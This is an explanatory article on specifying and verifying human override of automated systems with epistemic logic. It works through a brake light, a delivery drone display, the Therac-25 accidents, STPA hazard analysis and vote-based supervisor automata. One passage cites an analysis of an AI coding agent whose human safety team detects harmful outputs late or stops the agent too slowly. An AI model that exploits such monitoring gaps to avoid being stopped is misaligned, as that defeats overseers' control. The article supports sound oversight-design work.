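# Specifying and Verifying Human Override of Autonomous Systems with Epistemic Logic

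## Human supervisors, override and the logic of knowledge

Many automated and autonomous systems handle moment-to-moment control themselves while a person supervises and overrides them when something goes wrong. The supervisor may stop the machine, veto something it is about to do, or take control from it. Epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge and belief, began in philosophy. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1980s to reason about networks of computers, and researchers have since applied it to the people who supervise machines. Engineers can use it to specify and check whether a supervisor is ever in a position to know that an override is needed.

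An override requirement needs to specify that the human can tell when the machine's action is disallowed. The rule *if the machine's action is disallowed, the human overrides it* omits this condition, and the omission is easy to miss. If the display looks the same whether or not the action is disallowed, the human can follow the rule only by luck, and training or diligence will not help.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) describes two of the accidents, in which the operator went back and edited the treatment values so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen displayed the new values, but the machine delivered a dose based on the old ones. The operator could have withheld the treatment, but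 nothing on the screen gave her a reason to do so.

Requirements documents tend to treat the power to intervene separately from the information needed to use it. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. Eleven of them concern override and shut-down, while 35 concern the visibility of the system's status and are in a different branch of the taxonomy. This is a sensible way to sort requirements, but a design could meet every requirement in both groups and still fail its operator if the status display omitted the one fact the operator needs to decide whether to override. At least one requirement in the collection connects the two by requiring the system to give the operator enough information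 about a developing event to intervene effectively. "Enough" is vague, and epistemic logic offers a way to define it exactly.

### Stop, veto and takeover

"Override" covers three acts. A *stop* halts the machine. A *veto* cancels a single control action (a command that changes what the controlled system does) but leaves the machine running. In a *takeover*, the human supervisor starts issuing the control actions instead of the machine.

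The first two appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act (text of 27 July 2026). The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output; reversing it amounts to a late veto. The same list includes monitoring the system to detect anomalies as a separate item. For takeover, Mavridou and colleagues quote a requirement that the operator can override the automation and "assume partial or full manual control".

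The supervisor needs different knowledge for each of these acts. To stop the machine, she needs to know only that something is wrong, provided that halting is safe. To veto, she needs to know which control action is coming and that it is disallowed, before the action takes effect. To take over, she needs to know still more, because she must understand the state of the system well enough to choose better control actions herself. Mavridou and colleagues similarly argue that for a handover to work after a failure, the robot has to report the type and severity of the error, because the human cannot work out how to respond from a generic failure message.

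### Worlds that an operator cannot tell apart

Moses and Shamo's model has three agents: the human supervisor h, the machine m, and the environment e. The environment stands for everything else that matters, such as the traffic lights when h is a driver and m is a car. At any moment, each agent is in a *local state*, which contains all the information available to that agent. The three local states together make up the system's *global state* at that moment.

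A *proposition* is a statement about the system, such as "the brake fluid is low". Each basic proposition is either true or false in a given global state, and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) combine propositions into longer formulas. A *possible world* is one complete way the system could be at a moment. Two worlds are *indistinguishable* to an agent if the agent has the same local state in both. Agent i knows p, written K_i p, if p is true in every world that i cannot distinguish from the actual one.

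Moses and Shamo illustrate the idea with a car that has a warning light for low brake fluid. If the light is reliable, a driver who sees that it is off knows that the level is not below the critical mark, but she cannot tell whether the fluid is slowly leaking. If the light may be broken, she does not know whether the level is below the mark either. Assuming that a broken light always stays off, there are four possible worlds.

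| World | Brake fluid | Warning light | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | sufficient | working | dark |
| w2 | low | working | lit |
| w3 | sufficient | broken | dark |
| w4 | low | broken | dark |

Let *low* be the proposition that the fluid is low. In w2 the driver sees a lit light, no other world looks like that to her, and *low* is true there, so K_h low holds. In w1 the fluid is sufficient and the light works, but w1, w3 and w4 all look the same to her, and in w4 the fluid is low, so in w1 she does not know that the fluid is sufficient. She therefore knows whether the fluid is low only when the light is lit. If the light could also stick in the lit position, there would be a fifth world that looks the same to her as w2 but where the fluid is sufficient, and she would no longer know that the fluid is low when she sees a lit light.

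A display can also be always accurate yet omit information a supervisor needs. Moses and Shamo imagine a designer who, to cut costs, fits an aircraft with a single "wheels up" indicator, reasoning that the wheels are either up or down. When the indicator is off, the wheels may be locked down for landing or still being lowered. The pilot cannot tell which, and landing is permissible only if the wheels are locked down.

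### Runs, points and time

Supervision takes place over time, so the model needs histories as well as snapshots. A *run* r is one complete history of the system: it assigns a global state r(t) to each time t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *point* (r, t) is a run together with a time in it, and the points serve as the possible worlds. The system itself is the set R of all runs that could occur. Write r_i(t) for agent i's local state at the point (r, t). Two points are indistinguishable to i, written (r, t) ~_i (r′, t′), when r_i(t) = r′_i(t′). The truth clause for knowledge, which goes back in essentials to Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, then reads:

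(R, r, t) ⊨ K_i p if and only if (R, r′, t′) ⊨ p for every point (r′, t′) of R such that (r, t) ~_i (r′, t′)

The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the point on its left. Here t and t′ may differ, because an operator without a clock may be unable to tell an early point from a late one.

Two modelling choices matter a lot here, and the first is what the local state includes. If the driver's local state is only what the light shows now, the four worlds above cover every case. If it also includes what she remembers, and the light flashes at every ignition as a self-test, then when the light is dark this afternoon, she can rule out a bulb that was already dead this morning, because she remembers the flash, but not one that died on the way.

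The other is the choice of R. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a bed lamp and its switch. In the off position, the switch "knows" that the lamp is dark. In the on position, it knows that the lamp is shining only if R contains no run in which the bulb has burnt out or the cord or plug has failed. An analyst ascribes knowledge to a component from its local state and the list of possible runs, whether or not the component can think, so K_m makes as much sense as K_h. If an engineer leaves a fault out of R, the model credits the operator with more knowledge than she has.

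Runs also give a meaning to "always" and "eventually". The formula G p ("always p") is true at (r, t) if p is true at every point of r from t onward, and F p ("eventually p") is true if p is true at t or at some later point of r. The order of F and K_h changes the meaning. K_h F low describes a driver who knows that the fluid will run low, perhaps because a mechanic has told her about a leak. F K_h low describes a driver who will at some time know that it is low, perhaps only when the light comes on. The requirement G(low → K_h low) means that the driver knows the fluid is low whenever it is low. Under the weaker G(low → F K_h low), she may find out later. F sets no deadline, so the weaker formula can hold even if she learns of the problem only after the brakes have failed.

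### Three properties of knowledge at a display

Because indistinguishability means having the same local state, K_i has the properties of the logical system S5. Three of these properties matter most for an operator at a display.

A person h can know p only if p is true, which the logic writes as K_h p → p. Someone whose display might be wrong about p therefore does not count as knowing p, but the rule does not guarantee that displays are accurate. In w4, the light is dark and the fluid is low, so a driver who feels sure that all is well holds a false belief, which the logic writes with B_h.

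A person who knows something also knows that she knows it (K_h p → K_h K_h p). In w2 the driver knows that the fluid is low. Every world she cannot distinguish from w2 gives her the same local state, so she has the same knowledge in all of them and therefore knows that she knows. This principle is harmless for a light that is either lit or dark, but less obvious for a needle on a dial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reports an objection by the philosopher Timothy Williamson that starts from slightly inexact observation, and it applies naturally to a dial. An operator may be unable to tell 30 from 31, or 31 from 32, and so on, yet easily tell 30 from 40. Indistinguishability is then not transitive, and the principle depends on transitivity. The models avoid the problem by treating the local state as exact.

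If a person does not know p, she knows that she does not know it (¬K_h p → K_h ¬K_h p). When the light is off, the driver does not know whether the fluid is low, and by this property she knows that she does not know. This is the most doubtful of the three properties for real operators. World w4 counts as possible for the driver because the engineer put it in R, even if she has never considered that the bulb could fail. In that case, she does not know that she is ignorant and thinks the brakes are fine.

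The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who introduced possible worlds into the logic, rejected this third property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. For Hintikka, the alternatives to a person's present situation include situations in which she has learned something more. Before the driver opens the reservoir and looks, a situation in which she has looked is one of her alternatives. Once she has looked, her earlier ignorance is no longer an alternative. The relation therefore runs in only one direction, but the third property needs it to run in both. Sameness of local state does run in both directions, so anyone who defines knowledge by local states also gets the third property. That seems acceptable for computers, but for people it is one of the definition's idealisations, along with unlimited powers of deduction.

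### Why a rule about action is also a rule about knowledge

Knowledge matters even when an engineer's specification never mentions it, as Moses proved with the *knowledge of preconditions* theorem. The theorem concerns actions that depend only on the agent's local state, which Moses calls conscious actions. If p is a necessary condition for agent i to perform such an action, then K_i p is a necessary condition too.

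To prove this for a veto, suppose the specification permits the supervisor to veto only disallowed actions, and she vetoes one without knowing that it is disallowed. By the truth clause, there is some point she cannot distinguish from the actual one at which the action is allowed. Her local state is the same at both points and her choice depends only on that state, so she also vetoes the allowed action, which violates the specification. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay out only to customers with good credit. When it cannot reach the bank, it turns Alice away even though her credit is good. The bank's rule concerns only Alice's account, not what the machine knows, but the machine can comply only by refusing to pay her unless it knows her credit is good.

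The opening rule, *if the action is disallowed, override it*, has the condition on the other side, but the same argument applies to standing by. Under that rule a supervisor may refrain only when the action is allowed, so whenever she refrains she must know that it is allowed. Suppose the driver has the rule "if the fluid is low, pull over" and the light that may be broken. She must pull over when the light is lit, and also when it is dark, because she cannot then exclude w4. The only way to obey is never to drive. If she must also "pull over only if the fluid is low", she has no way to obey both rules. Each rule is reasonable in itself, but the display makes them impossible to follow together, and better training would not change that.

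The theorem assumes that an agent's local state determines what it does. That is a fair description of a deterministic program, but the theorem does not cover a tired operator whose hand slips, unless the modeller includes the fatigue and the slip in the model.

### From Hintikka to human operators

The formal study of epistemic logic is usually dated to a 1951 work by Georg Henrik von Wright, and its use of possible worlds to Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka later described the idea as dividing all possible worlds into those in accordance with a person's attitude and those incompatible with it, in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*. Halpern and Moses applied this to distributed computing in a 1984 conference paper (journal version 1990). They had noticed that protocol designers constantly talked about what a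 processor "knows" once an acknowledgement arrives, while the formal proofs avoided the word. They treated the points of a system as the possible worlds and the processors as the agents, and defined what a group knows as well as what each member knows. Ricker and Rudie, in papers of 2000 and 2007, brought the logic into control theory, where a supervisor automaton is a program that allows or blocks events. As *Do What You Know* (2021) puts it, the knowledge operator can express that an agent "knows that a certain event must be disabled". Most of this work concerned systems with no human in them. In 2013, Moses and Shamo made one of the agents a person and set a standard for that person's knowledge called adequacy, which requires that the operator always be able to recognise when the system's current behaviour is unacceptable.

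## Writing that a supervisor knows an action is disallowed

Moses and Shamo state their adequacy standard using a single proposition that is true when the system's current behaviour is unacceptable. What counts as unacceptable depends on the application, so an engineer has to define it before checking anything. A hazard analysis is a good source for the definition.

For example, a delivery drone flies to a drop area and releases its load, but it must not release it over people. A human supervisor watches a display and can block, or veto, the release.

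### From a hazard analysis to dis(a)

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as problems of control, not only as broken parts. SAE International published a standard for it, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, in 2025. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. First, analysts decide which losses to prevent and which system states, called hazards, could lead to them. Second, they diagram the human and automatic controllers, with the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. Third, they identify when each command would be unsafe. Fourth, they work out how each unsafe command could come about.

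The third step produces a list of *unsafe control actions*. A control action is unsafe in a given context if it leads to a hazard in the worst-case environment. The context matters because engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic wheel brakes, which should engage on landing but not during a normal takeoff. Each entry includes the controller, the type of unsafe action, the control action, the context and the hazard. For the drone, an entry might read: *the flight computer provides the release command while people are in the drop area, so the load may hit them*.

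"Provides" is one of four types. The others are not providing a command, providing it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon.

The list gives a definition of *disallowed*. If the analysts found that giving control action a is unsafe in the contexts c₁, …, cₙ, then

dis(a) ↔ c₁ ∨ … ∨ cₙ

where ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if". The drone has only one such context, so dis(release) is true exactly when the drop area is occupied. Contexts that involve timing fit the same definition, because a point (r, t) belongs to a whole history and the context can refer to what happened earlier. For an entry about an omission, the engineer can treat waiting as the control action.

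Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true state of affairs, not what a controller believes. It would be a mistake to write that the brakes engage "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because the false belief is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs in the fourth step. The logic needs the same distinction, since dis(release) is a fact about the ground under the drone and K_h dis(release) is a fact about the supervisor. If an analyst wrote "while the detector reports people" as the context, dropping the load on people the detector had missed would count as allowed.

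Analysts also ignore safeguards at this stage. Unwanted braking stays on the list even though the pilots might notice it and switch off the brake computer in time. Similarly, a drone's bad releases are still disallowed even if its supervisor is good at catching them.

The definition of dis(a) is only as complete as the analysis behind it. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a context within a type. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company and acknowledges that other analysts would plausibly arrive at different hazards. If the analysis misses a context, dis(a) is false there, and a proof that the supervisor always knows when dis(a) is true will not reveal the gap.

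### Formulas without knowledge

Engineers can already turn such a list into logic without mentioning knowledge. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, generate formulas automatically from tables of unsafe control actions. For the type "provides", they use a rule from earlier work by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues. In the notation used here, it is

G(dis(a) → ¬does_m(a))

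where does_m(a) means that the machine is performing a. The machine must never give the command when it is disallowed.

They describe the context using variables from the controller's *process model*, its internal picture of the world, and this causes a problem. If the drone's variable for the drop area holds the detector's reading, the flight computer satisfies the formula even when it drops the load on people the detector has missed. If the variable stands for the true state of the area, the computer has to obey a rule about something it may be unable to observe. With K_m and K_h, an engineer can express the fact and each agent's knowledge of it separately.

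The supervisor's override is itself a control action, so it can be unsafe too. In the aircraft example, it is unsafe for the crew to leave the brake computer on when the brakes behave abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes are working normally and the crew needs its anti-skid function. A specification that counts only missed overrides would ignore the second case. Carlucci and colleagues consider a human safety team that stops an AI agent only after it has produced harmful outputs. In one of their scenarios, the team doesn't know in time that it should stop the agent, because the warning signal arrives late or never. In another, the team knows this but its decision procedure is slow.

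### Three worlds under the drone

Suppose a detector scans the drop area for people, and the supervisor sees only a display. The display is red if the detector reports people and green otherwise. A failed detector reports nothing, so the display is green in that case too.

| World | Drop area | Detector | Display | dis(release) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | clear | working | green | false |
| w2 | occupied | working | red | true |
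| w3 | occupied | failed | green | true |

The supervisor's local state is the colour of the display. The display is red only in w2, and release is disallowed there, so K_h dis(release) holds in w2. Release is also disallowed in w3, but she cannot tell w3 from w1, where release is allowed, so in w3 she does not know that release is disallowed.

In w1, release is allowed, but the supervisor cannot exclude w3, so she does not know that it is allowed. K_h ¬dis(release) is false in every world. Although the detector works perfectly in w1, the possibility that it has failed keeps her from knowing that the area is clear.

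*Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) covers a much more general version of this problem, in networks where some agents may fail in arbitrary ways. An agent in such a network can never know that an event has happened. It can know at most that the event happened if the agent itself is working correctly. Similarly, when the display is green, the drone supervisor knows that *if the detector is working, the area is clear*, because this is true in both w1 and w3. But she cannot work out from this whether to block the release.

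### Two rules for blocking

The supervisor's decision can depend on her knowledge in two obvious ways. Under a *permissive rule*, she blocks the release if she knows it is disallowed, written K_h dis(release). Under a *cautious rule*, she blocks it unless she knows it is allowed, written K_h ¬dis(release).

| World | Correct decision | Permissive rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | let it release | lets it release | blocks |
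| w2 | block | blocks | blocks |
| w3 | block | **lets it release** | blocks |

The permissive rule misses w3 and drops the load on people. The cautious rule blocks every release, so the drone never delivers anything.

With any display, the permissive rule never blocks an allowed action and the cautious rule never lets a disallowed one through, because whatever the supervisor knows is true. The rules differ only when she does not know whether an action is allowed, in which case the permissive rule lets it through and the cautious rule blocks it. A requirement such as "the supervisor shall block disallowed releases" does not specify which rule she should follow.

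With this display, any rule that depends only on what the supervisor sees gives the same decision in w1 and w3, and that decision is wrong in one of them. Moses and Shamo likewise conclude for their own model that if the system can be in a bad state without the operator knowing it in the possible-worlds sense, no account of how she reasons will make her knowledge both true and adequate, so the design has to change.

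### Repairing the display

Suppose the detector tests itself before each release, and the display also turns red whenever the self-test fails. Now w3 is red. The supervisor cannot tell w2 from w3, but release is disallowed in both, so she knows it is disallowed. Only w1 is green, so in w1 she knows that release is allowed. Both rules now give the correct decision in all three worlds.

Moses and Shamo repair the Therac-25 in much the same way, by making a dangerous world look different from a safe one. Their modified machine indicates that it is not ready whenever it has not processed the operator's edits, and they prove that the operator's knowledge is then satisfactory.

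But the three worlds omit a fourth, w4, in which a detector fails while the area is clear. The repaired display is red in w4, even though release is allowed there, so the supervisor can no longer infer from a red display that release is disallowed. K_h dis(release) therefore holds in no world, and under the permissive rule she never blocks release, not even in w2. The cautious rule works much better. It allows release in w1 and blocks it in w2, w3 and w4, so its only mistake is a needless block in w4.

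A third colour would help a little. If the display turns amber when the self-test fails, red again means that the area is occupied and green means that it is clear. But the display is amber in both w3 and w4, so the supervisor still cannot tell which of them she is in. No colour scheme can separate them, because the broken detector was the only source of information about the area.

The engineer can instead change the rule to forbid any release while the detector is out of order. Then dis(release) is true if the area is occupied *or* the detector has failed, so release is also disallowed in w4. The two-colour display is now sufficient, because release is disallowed in every red world and allowed in the green one. The new rule fits STPA's definition of an unsafe control action, because a failed detector is a true state of the system, not a belief, and releasing the load in that state leads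 to the hazard in the worst environment, with people below. The delivery in w4 is still lost, but the designers' acceptance of that loss is now explicit in the specification.

All of this assumes that the self-test catches every failure. If the detector can fail and still pass its test, there is another world with an occupied area and a green display, so the supervisor again cannot tell from a green display whether the area is occupied.

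### Knowing the facts and knowing the rule

A better display does not help a supervisor who has never learned that releasing over people is forbidden. Moses and Shamo accordingly require two sorts of knowledge from an operator: knowledge of the system's current state and knowledge of the rules in its specification. In the logic, they appear as two premises:

K_h occupied ∧ K_h(occupied → dis(release)) → K_h dis(release)

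If she knows that the area is occupied and that release is disallowed when it is occupied, then she knows that release is disallowed. With the original display, she does not know in w3 that the area is occupied.

In all the models so far, the supervisor automatically knows the rule. It is true in every world, so by the truth clause for knowledge she knows it in every world. The same holds for the whole rulebook, even if she has never read it. To represent a supervisor who is unsure of the rule, the engineer has to let the rule vary between worlds, as the state of the detector does.

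Suppose the people below are the ground crew waiting for the load. In world w2a, the rulebook forbids releasing over anyone, while in w2b it makes an exception for ground crew. The display is red in both. A supervisor who does not remember the rulebook cannot tell these worlds apart, so she knows that the area is occupied but not that release is disallowed. Training in the rulebook would let her tell them apart, because what she has learned is part of her local state, but it would not help her in w3.

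STPA's fourth step makes a similar distinction. In one scenario from Leveson and Thomas, the brakes behave abnormally and the crew sees a fault indication, but nobody switches off the brake computer, because the operating procedures don't include that step for this indication. The remedy is a better procedure. They separate this from cases where the controller has a wrong picture of the system, which can happen because feedback is incorrect, late, or never arrives, because the controller misreads or ignores it, or because the designers never provided it. The green display in w3 is incorrect feedback. Misreading is harder to represent, since under K_h the supervisor knows everything that follows from her local state.

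A supervisor can also know that an action is disallowed without knowing why. Suppose the rules forbid release in high wind as well, and one red lamp signals either condition. When it is lit, she knows that the area is occupied or the wind is too high, but she may know neither individually. She knows enough to veto the release, but if she wants to take over and fly the drone to a better place, she needs to know which condition holds.

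### Why exact override requires knowledge

The drone example illustrates a general consequence of Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions theorem. Under this theorem, if an agent performs a conscious action only when p is true, it must know p whenever it performs the action.

Now let *block* mean that the supervisor blocks control action a, and suppose the specification is "override exactly when disallowed". This means that block ↔ dis(a) holds at every point. She blocks only disallowed actions, so dis(a) is a necessary condition for blocking, and by the theorem block → K_h dis(a). She also blocks every disallowed action, so dis(a) → block. Together these give

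dis(a) → K_h dis(a)

at every point of the system. Whenever the action is disallowed, the supervisor has to know it. Moses calls a fact with this property *local* to the agent. Exact override thus requires a fact about the ground under the drone to be local to a person who may be sitting miles away.

The first formula implies a second, ¬dis(a) → K_h ¬dis(a), which prevents needless blocks, so the second does not have to be added separately. Suppose a is allowed at some point, and the supervisor cannot distinguish that point from another where a is disallowed. By the first formula, she knows at the other point that a is disallowed, so a must be disallowed at every point that looks the same to her, including the one where it is allowed, which is a contradiction. The original drone display fails both formulas because of the same pair of worlds, w1 and w3.

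The formula is also sufficient, provided that the supervisor can act in time and the override works. If the formula holds throughout R, a supervisor who follows the permissive rule then overrides exactly when she should. Where several controllers can each block the action, no single controller has to recognise every disallowed case.

Many designers would settle for less than exact override. They might accept some needless blocks, provided that the supervisor lets no disallowed release through and the drone still delivers something. Letting a release go ahead is also a conscious choice, and the specification permits it only when the release is allowed, so by the theorem she must know that it is allowed. This design therefore needs K_h ¬dis(release) to hold in some worlds, but K_h dis(release) need not hold in any. The two-colour display with the self-test meets this standard in the model with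 w4, even though it fails the standard for exact override.

### When the detector is only usually right

Real detectors and self-tests sometimes miss things, so an engineer may have to accept a requirement such as "when the drone releases its load, the area is clear with probability at least 99.5%". In the original three-world model, if people are in the drop area on 10% of flights and the detector misses them 1% of the time, then w1 has probability 90%, w2 9.9% and w3 0.1%. When the display is green, the area is clear with probability 0.900/0.901, or about 99.9%. A supervisor who lets the drone release on green meets the requirement, although she never *knows* that the area is clear.

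Zamir and Moses (2020) extended the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem to requirements like this in *Probably Approximately Knowing*. Their main result is that the agent's average degree of belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition is true when it acts. This depends on an independence assumption that can fail if the agent chooses its actions partly at random, though they expect it to hold in most practical cases. They also show that if the required probability is 1 − ε² and the agent meets it, then its degree of belief is at least 1 − ε on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the occasions when it acts. For example, an agent that meets a 99% requirement is at least 90% sure of the condition on at least 90% of those occasions.

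A system can meet a probability requirement on average and still make bad individual decisions. Zamir and Moses give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who should fire together with a probability of at least 95% whenever Alice fires. Alice sends Bob two messages, each of which gets lost with a probability of 10%. Bob fires if he receives at least one, and Alice fires regardless, so they succeed with a probability of 99%. But Bob also replies to say whether he received a message, and 0.9% of the time Alice receives a "No" before she fires. She then fires although she is certain that Bob will not.

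The drone example has the same loophole. With the figures above, the supervisor could ignore one red display in thirty, picked at random, and the area would still be clear on slightly more than 99.5% of releases. Each time she ignored a red display, she would know that there were people below. An engineer who relaxes the requirement to a probability should therefore also keep a strict one, G(K_h dis(a) → block), which requires the supervisor always to block an action she knows to be disallowed.

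## Joint decisions by several supervisors to allow or block an action

A lone supervisor can override exactly only if she recognises every disallowed action. In a team, each member can know less, because only one of them needs to recognise any given disallowed action. Control theorists studying the supervisory control of discrete-event systems have worked out how much the members need to know. Their supervisors are programs, called supervisor automata, that can allow or veto an action but cannot take over.

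In *Know Means No* (2000), Ricker and Rudie described supervisor automata that communicate when they know too little to decide on their own. In 2007 they published a policy that lets one supervisor rely on what another knows without exchanging messages.

### The plant and the state estimates

A discrete-event system changes state whenever an event happens. The *plant* G consists of a finite list of states, the events that can occur in each state, and the states they lead to, so G contains everything that is physically possible. The *legal part* E is the part of G that the specification permits. Once the plant has left E, no later event can make its history legal again.

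Each supervisor automaton *observes* some events and *controls* some events, not necessarily the same ones. It can block only the events it controls. No supervisor controls certain events, such as a person walking into a drone's drop area. The theory therefore has a separate condition, *controllability*, which requires that no uncontrolled event lead from a legal state to an illegal one.

A supervisor automaton uses the events it has observed so far to compute a *state estimate*, the set of all states the plant could now be in. A possible world consists of the plant's actual state and every supervisor's estimate. Supervisor automaton i's local state is its own estimate, so K_i p means that p holds in every possible world where i has that same estimate.

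For each event σ there are two propositions. σ_G means that σ is possible in the current state, and σ_E means that σ is possible and legal there. An event is disallowed if it is possible but not legal:

dis(σ) ↔ σ_G ∧ ¬σ_E

The formula K_i dis(σ) means "agent i knows that σ must be disabled." It is true when σ is possible and illegal in every state in i's estimate.

### Four votes

*Do What You Know* describes Ricker and Rudie's 2007 policy for two supervisor automata, i and j, that both control σ. Each supervisor has four possible votes and casts the first one in this list whose condition holds.

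| Vote | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| on | K_i(¬σ_G ∨ σ_E) | i knows that allowing σ would break no rule |
| off | K_i ¬σ_E | i knows that blocking σ would stop nothing legal |
| weak off | K_i(σ_E → K_j(¬σ_G ∨ σ_E)) | i knows that if σ is legal, j knows that allowing it would break no rule |
| abstain | none of the above | |

The formula for *on* is the same as K_i ¬dis(σ). The formula for *off* is slightly weaker than K_i dis(σ), because it also covers states where σ is impossible and blocking it does no harm.

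A *fusion rule* combines the two supervisors' votes into one decision. An off vote blocks the event σ. If there is no off vote, an on vote allows σ. If there is no off or on vote, a weak off vote blocks σ, and if both supervisors abstain, σ goes ahead. One supervisor can vote off while the other votes on only if σ is impossible, because an off vote implies that σ is not legal and an on vote implies that it is not disallowed.

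A supervisor automaton's "weak off" vote blocks σ unless the other supervisor votes "on". The automaton casts it when it does not know whether σ is legal, but knows that whenever blocking σ would be a mistake, the other supervisor has enough information to vote "on".

For example, suppose the delivery drone is allowed to release its load over the ground crew if they have taken shelter. A crew in the drop area can radio "sheltered" or "hold", or say nothing. Supervisor automaton A₁ reads a people detector that always works, and A₂ monitors the radio.

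| World | Drop area | Radio | dis(release) | A₁ votes | A₂ votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | clear | silent | false | on | weak off | allow |
| w2 | occupied | silent | true | weak off | weak off | block |
| w3 | occupied | "sheltered" | false | weak off | on | allow |
| w4 | occupied | "hold" | true | weak off | off | block |

In w2, neither A₁ nor A₂ knows that release is disallowed. A₁ detects people but cannot exclude w3, where the crew is in shelter. A₂ hears nothing and cannot exclude w1, where the area is clear. But A₁ knows that A₂ would have heard if the crew were in shelter, and A₂ knows that A₁ would have detected it if the area were clear. Both therefore vote weak off, and the drone keeps its load. If they could pool their information, they would know that release is disallowed, but the policy produces the same decision without any messages between them.

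### Inference-observability

The policy does not work for every plant. It works when the plant and its legal part are *inference-observable*, which means that for every event σ, in every world, there are supervisor automata i and j (possibly the same one) such that

¬σ_G ∨ σ_E ∨ K_i(σ_E → K_j(¬σ_G ∨ σ_E))

The first two terms cover the worlds where σ may go ahead, so the third is needed only where σ is disallowed. If i and j are different, the third term is the condition for weak off. If they are the same, *Do What You Know* proves that it reduces to "i knows enough to vote on or off". Since i cannot know that a disallowed event is allowed, i must then know enough to vote off. Inference-observability therefore requires that whenever an event is disallowed, at least one supervisor knows enough to vote off or weak off. For a single supervisor, the corresponding requirement was dis(a) → K_h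 dis(a).

The condition is sufficient. When σ is disallowed, at least one supervisor votes off or weak off, and nobody votes on, because voting on requires knowing that σ is allowed. The event is therefore blocked. When σ is allowed, nobody votes off, because voting off requires knowing that σ is disallowed. If one supervisor votes weak off, the other knows that σ is allowed and votes on, which overrides the weak off vote. If nobody votes weak off, nothing blocks the event.

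The condition is also necessary, no matter how an engineer designs the two programs, if it has two limits. It must cover only events that the programs control, and it must count a world as possible only if the plant can reach it without breaking the specification. The 2007 version has neither limit. Suppose the limited condition fails in a world w where σ is disallowed. Only an off or a weak off decision can block σ there.

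If i votes "off" in w, it also votes "off" in some world that looks the same to it as w and where σ is legal, so it blocks a legal event. If i votes "weak off", then in some world w′ that looks the same to i as w, σ is legal but j does not know that it may go ahead. For σ to go ahead in w′, j would have to vote "on" there. But j would then also vote "on" in some world w″ that looks the same to j as w′ and where σ is disallowed, and σ would go ahead there. This last step relies on Ritsuka and Rudie's version of the fusion rule, which leaves the combination of "on" and "off" undefined, so i cannot block σ in w″ by voting "off".

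A designer can also use a failure of the condition to locate the problem. Suppose the drone has no radio. A₂ then observes nothing, and A₁ cannot tell w2, w3 and w4 apart. Release is legal in w3 but nobody knows it, so A₁ has no grounds for a weak off and abstains. A₂ also abstains, and because two abstentions allow the event, the drone drops its load on people in w2. The designer can fix this by forbidding release over anyone, sheltered or not. Release is then disallowed in w2, w3 and w4, so A₁ knows enough to vote off in all three.

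*Do What You Know* works through an abstract plant with the same problem. An event is legal in one state and illegal in another, and neither supervisor automaton can distinguish the two states, so even sharing their observations would not help. The remedies are to make the event illegal in both states or legal in both. For the drone, only making it illegal in both is acceptable.

### States that correct control never reaches

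Ritsuka and Rudie found that the 2007 form of the condition was too strict. Their counterexample is a plant with four states and two events, α and γ. Its one supervisor automaton observes neither event and can block only γ. In state 1, α is legal and γ is illegal. If γ happened, the plant would enter state 2, where α is also illegal.

The supervisor automaton can control this plant by always blocking γ, which keeps the plant out of state 2. But the 2007 condition applies to every physically reachable state, including state 2, where it requires at least one supervisor to have grounds to block α. The supervisor automaton cannot distinguish state 2 from state 1, where α is legal, so the condition fails even though the plant can be controlled.

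They repair the condition by changing which worlds count as possible. Two worlds are now indistinguishable to i only if i's estimate is the same in both and both are legal. This excludes state 2, and the formula can stay the same. They also restrict the condition to controllable events and leave uncontrollable events to controllability. That restriction alone would have been enough for this plant, but if α were controllable too, the old condition would still fail at state 2.

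As a side effect of the repair, no world counts as indistinguishable from an illegal world, not even that world itself. Supervisor i knows a statement if it is true in every world that i cannot distinguish from the current one. In an illegal world there are no such worlds to check, so the condition holds for every statement. Every supervisor automaton then "knows" both that the drop area is clear and that it is occupied. The principle K_i p → p, which separated knowledge from belief, therefore fails in illegal worlds.

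*Do What You Know* defends this on the ground that a supervisor automaton may assume the plant is in a legal state as long as all decisions so far have been correct. If the plant has already broken the specification, no later decision can undo that. This is a reasonable defence for programs that an engineer has proved correct.

It is a poor fit for human override, since people often need to press a stop button because something has already gone wrong. If an engineer used these worlds for a human supervisor and checked the requirement G(dis(a) → K_h dis(a)), it would hold automatically in every illegal state, so a display that went blank after the first error would pass.

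Ritsuka and Rudie considered another repair but rejected it because it would clutter the formulas. That repair keeps the ordinary notion of indistinguishability and states the assumption explicitly each time, as K_i(*legal* → p), where *legal* means that the plant has not yet left E. For a human supervisor, it seems better to me than the tidier version, because K_h stays truthful and the formula shows that what she knows depends on nothing having gone wrong so far.

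### Larger teams and a fifth vote

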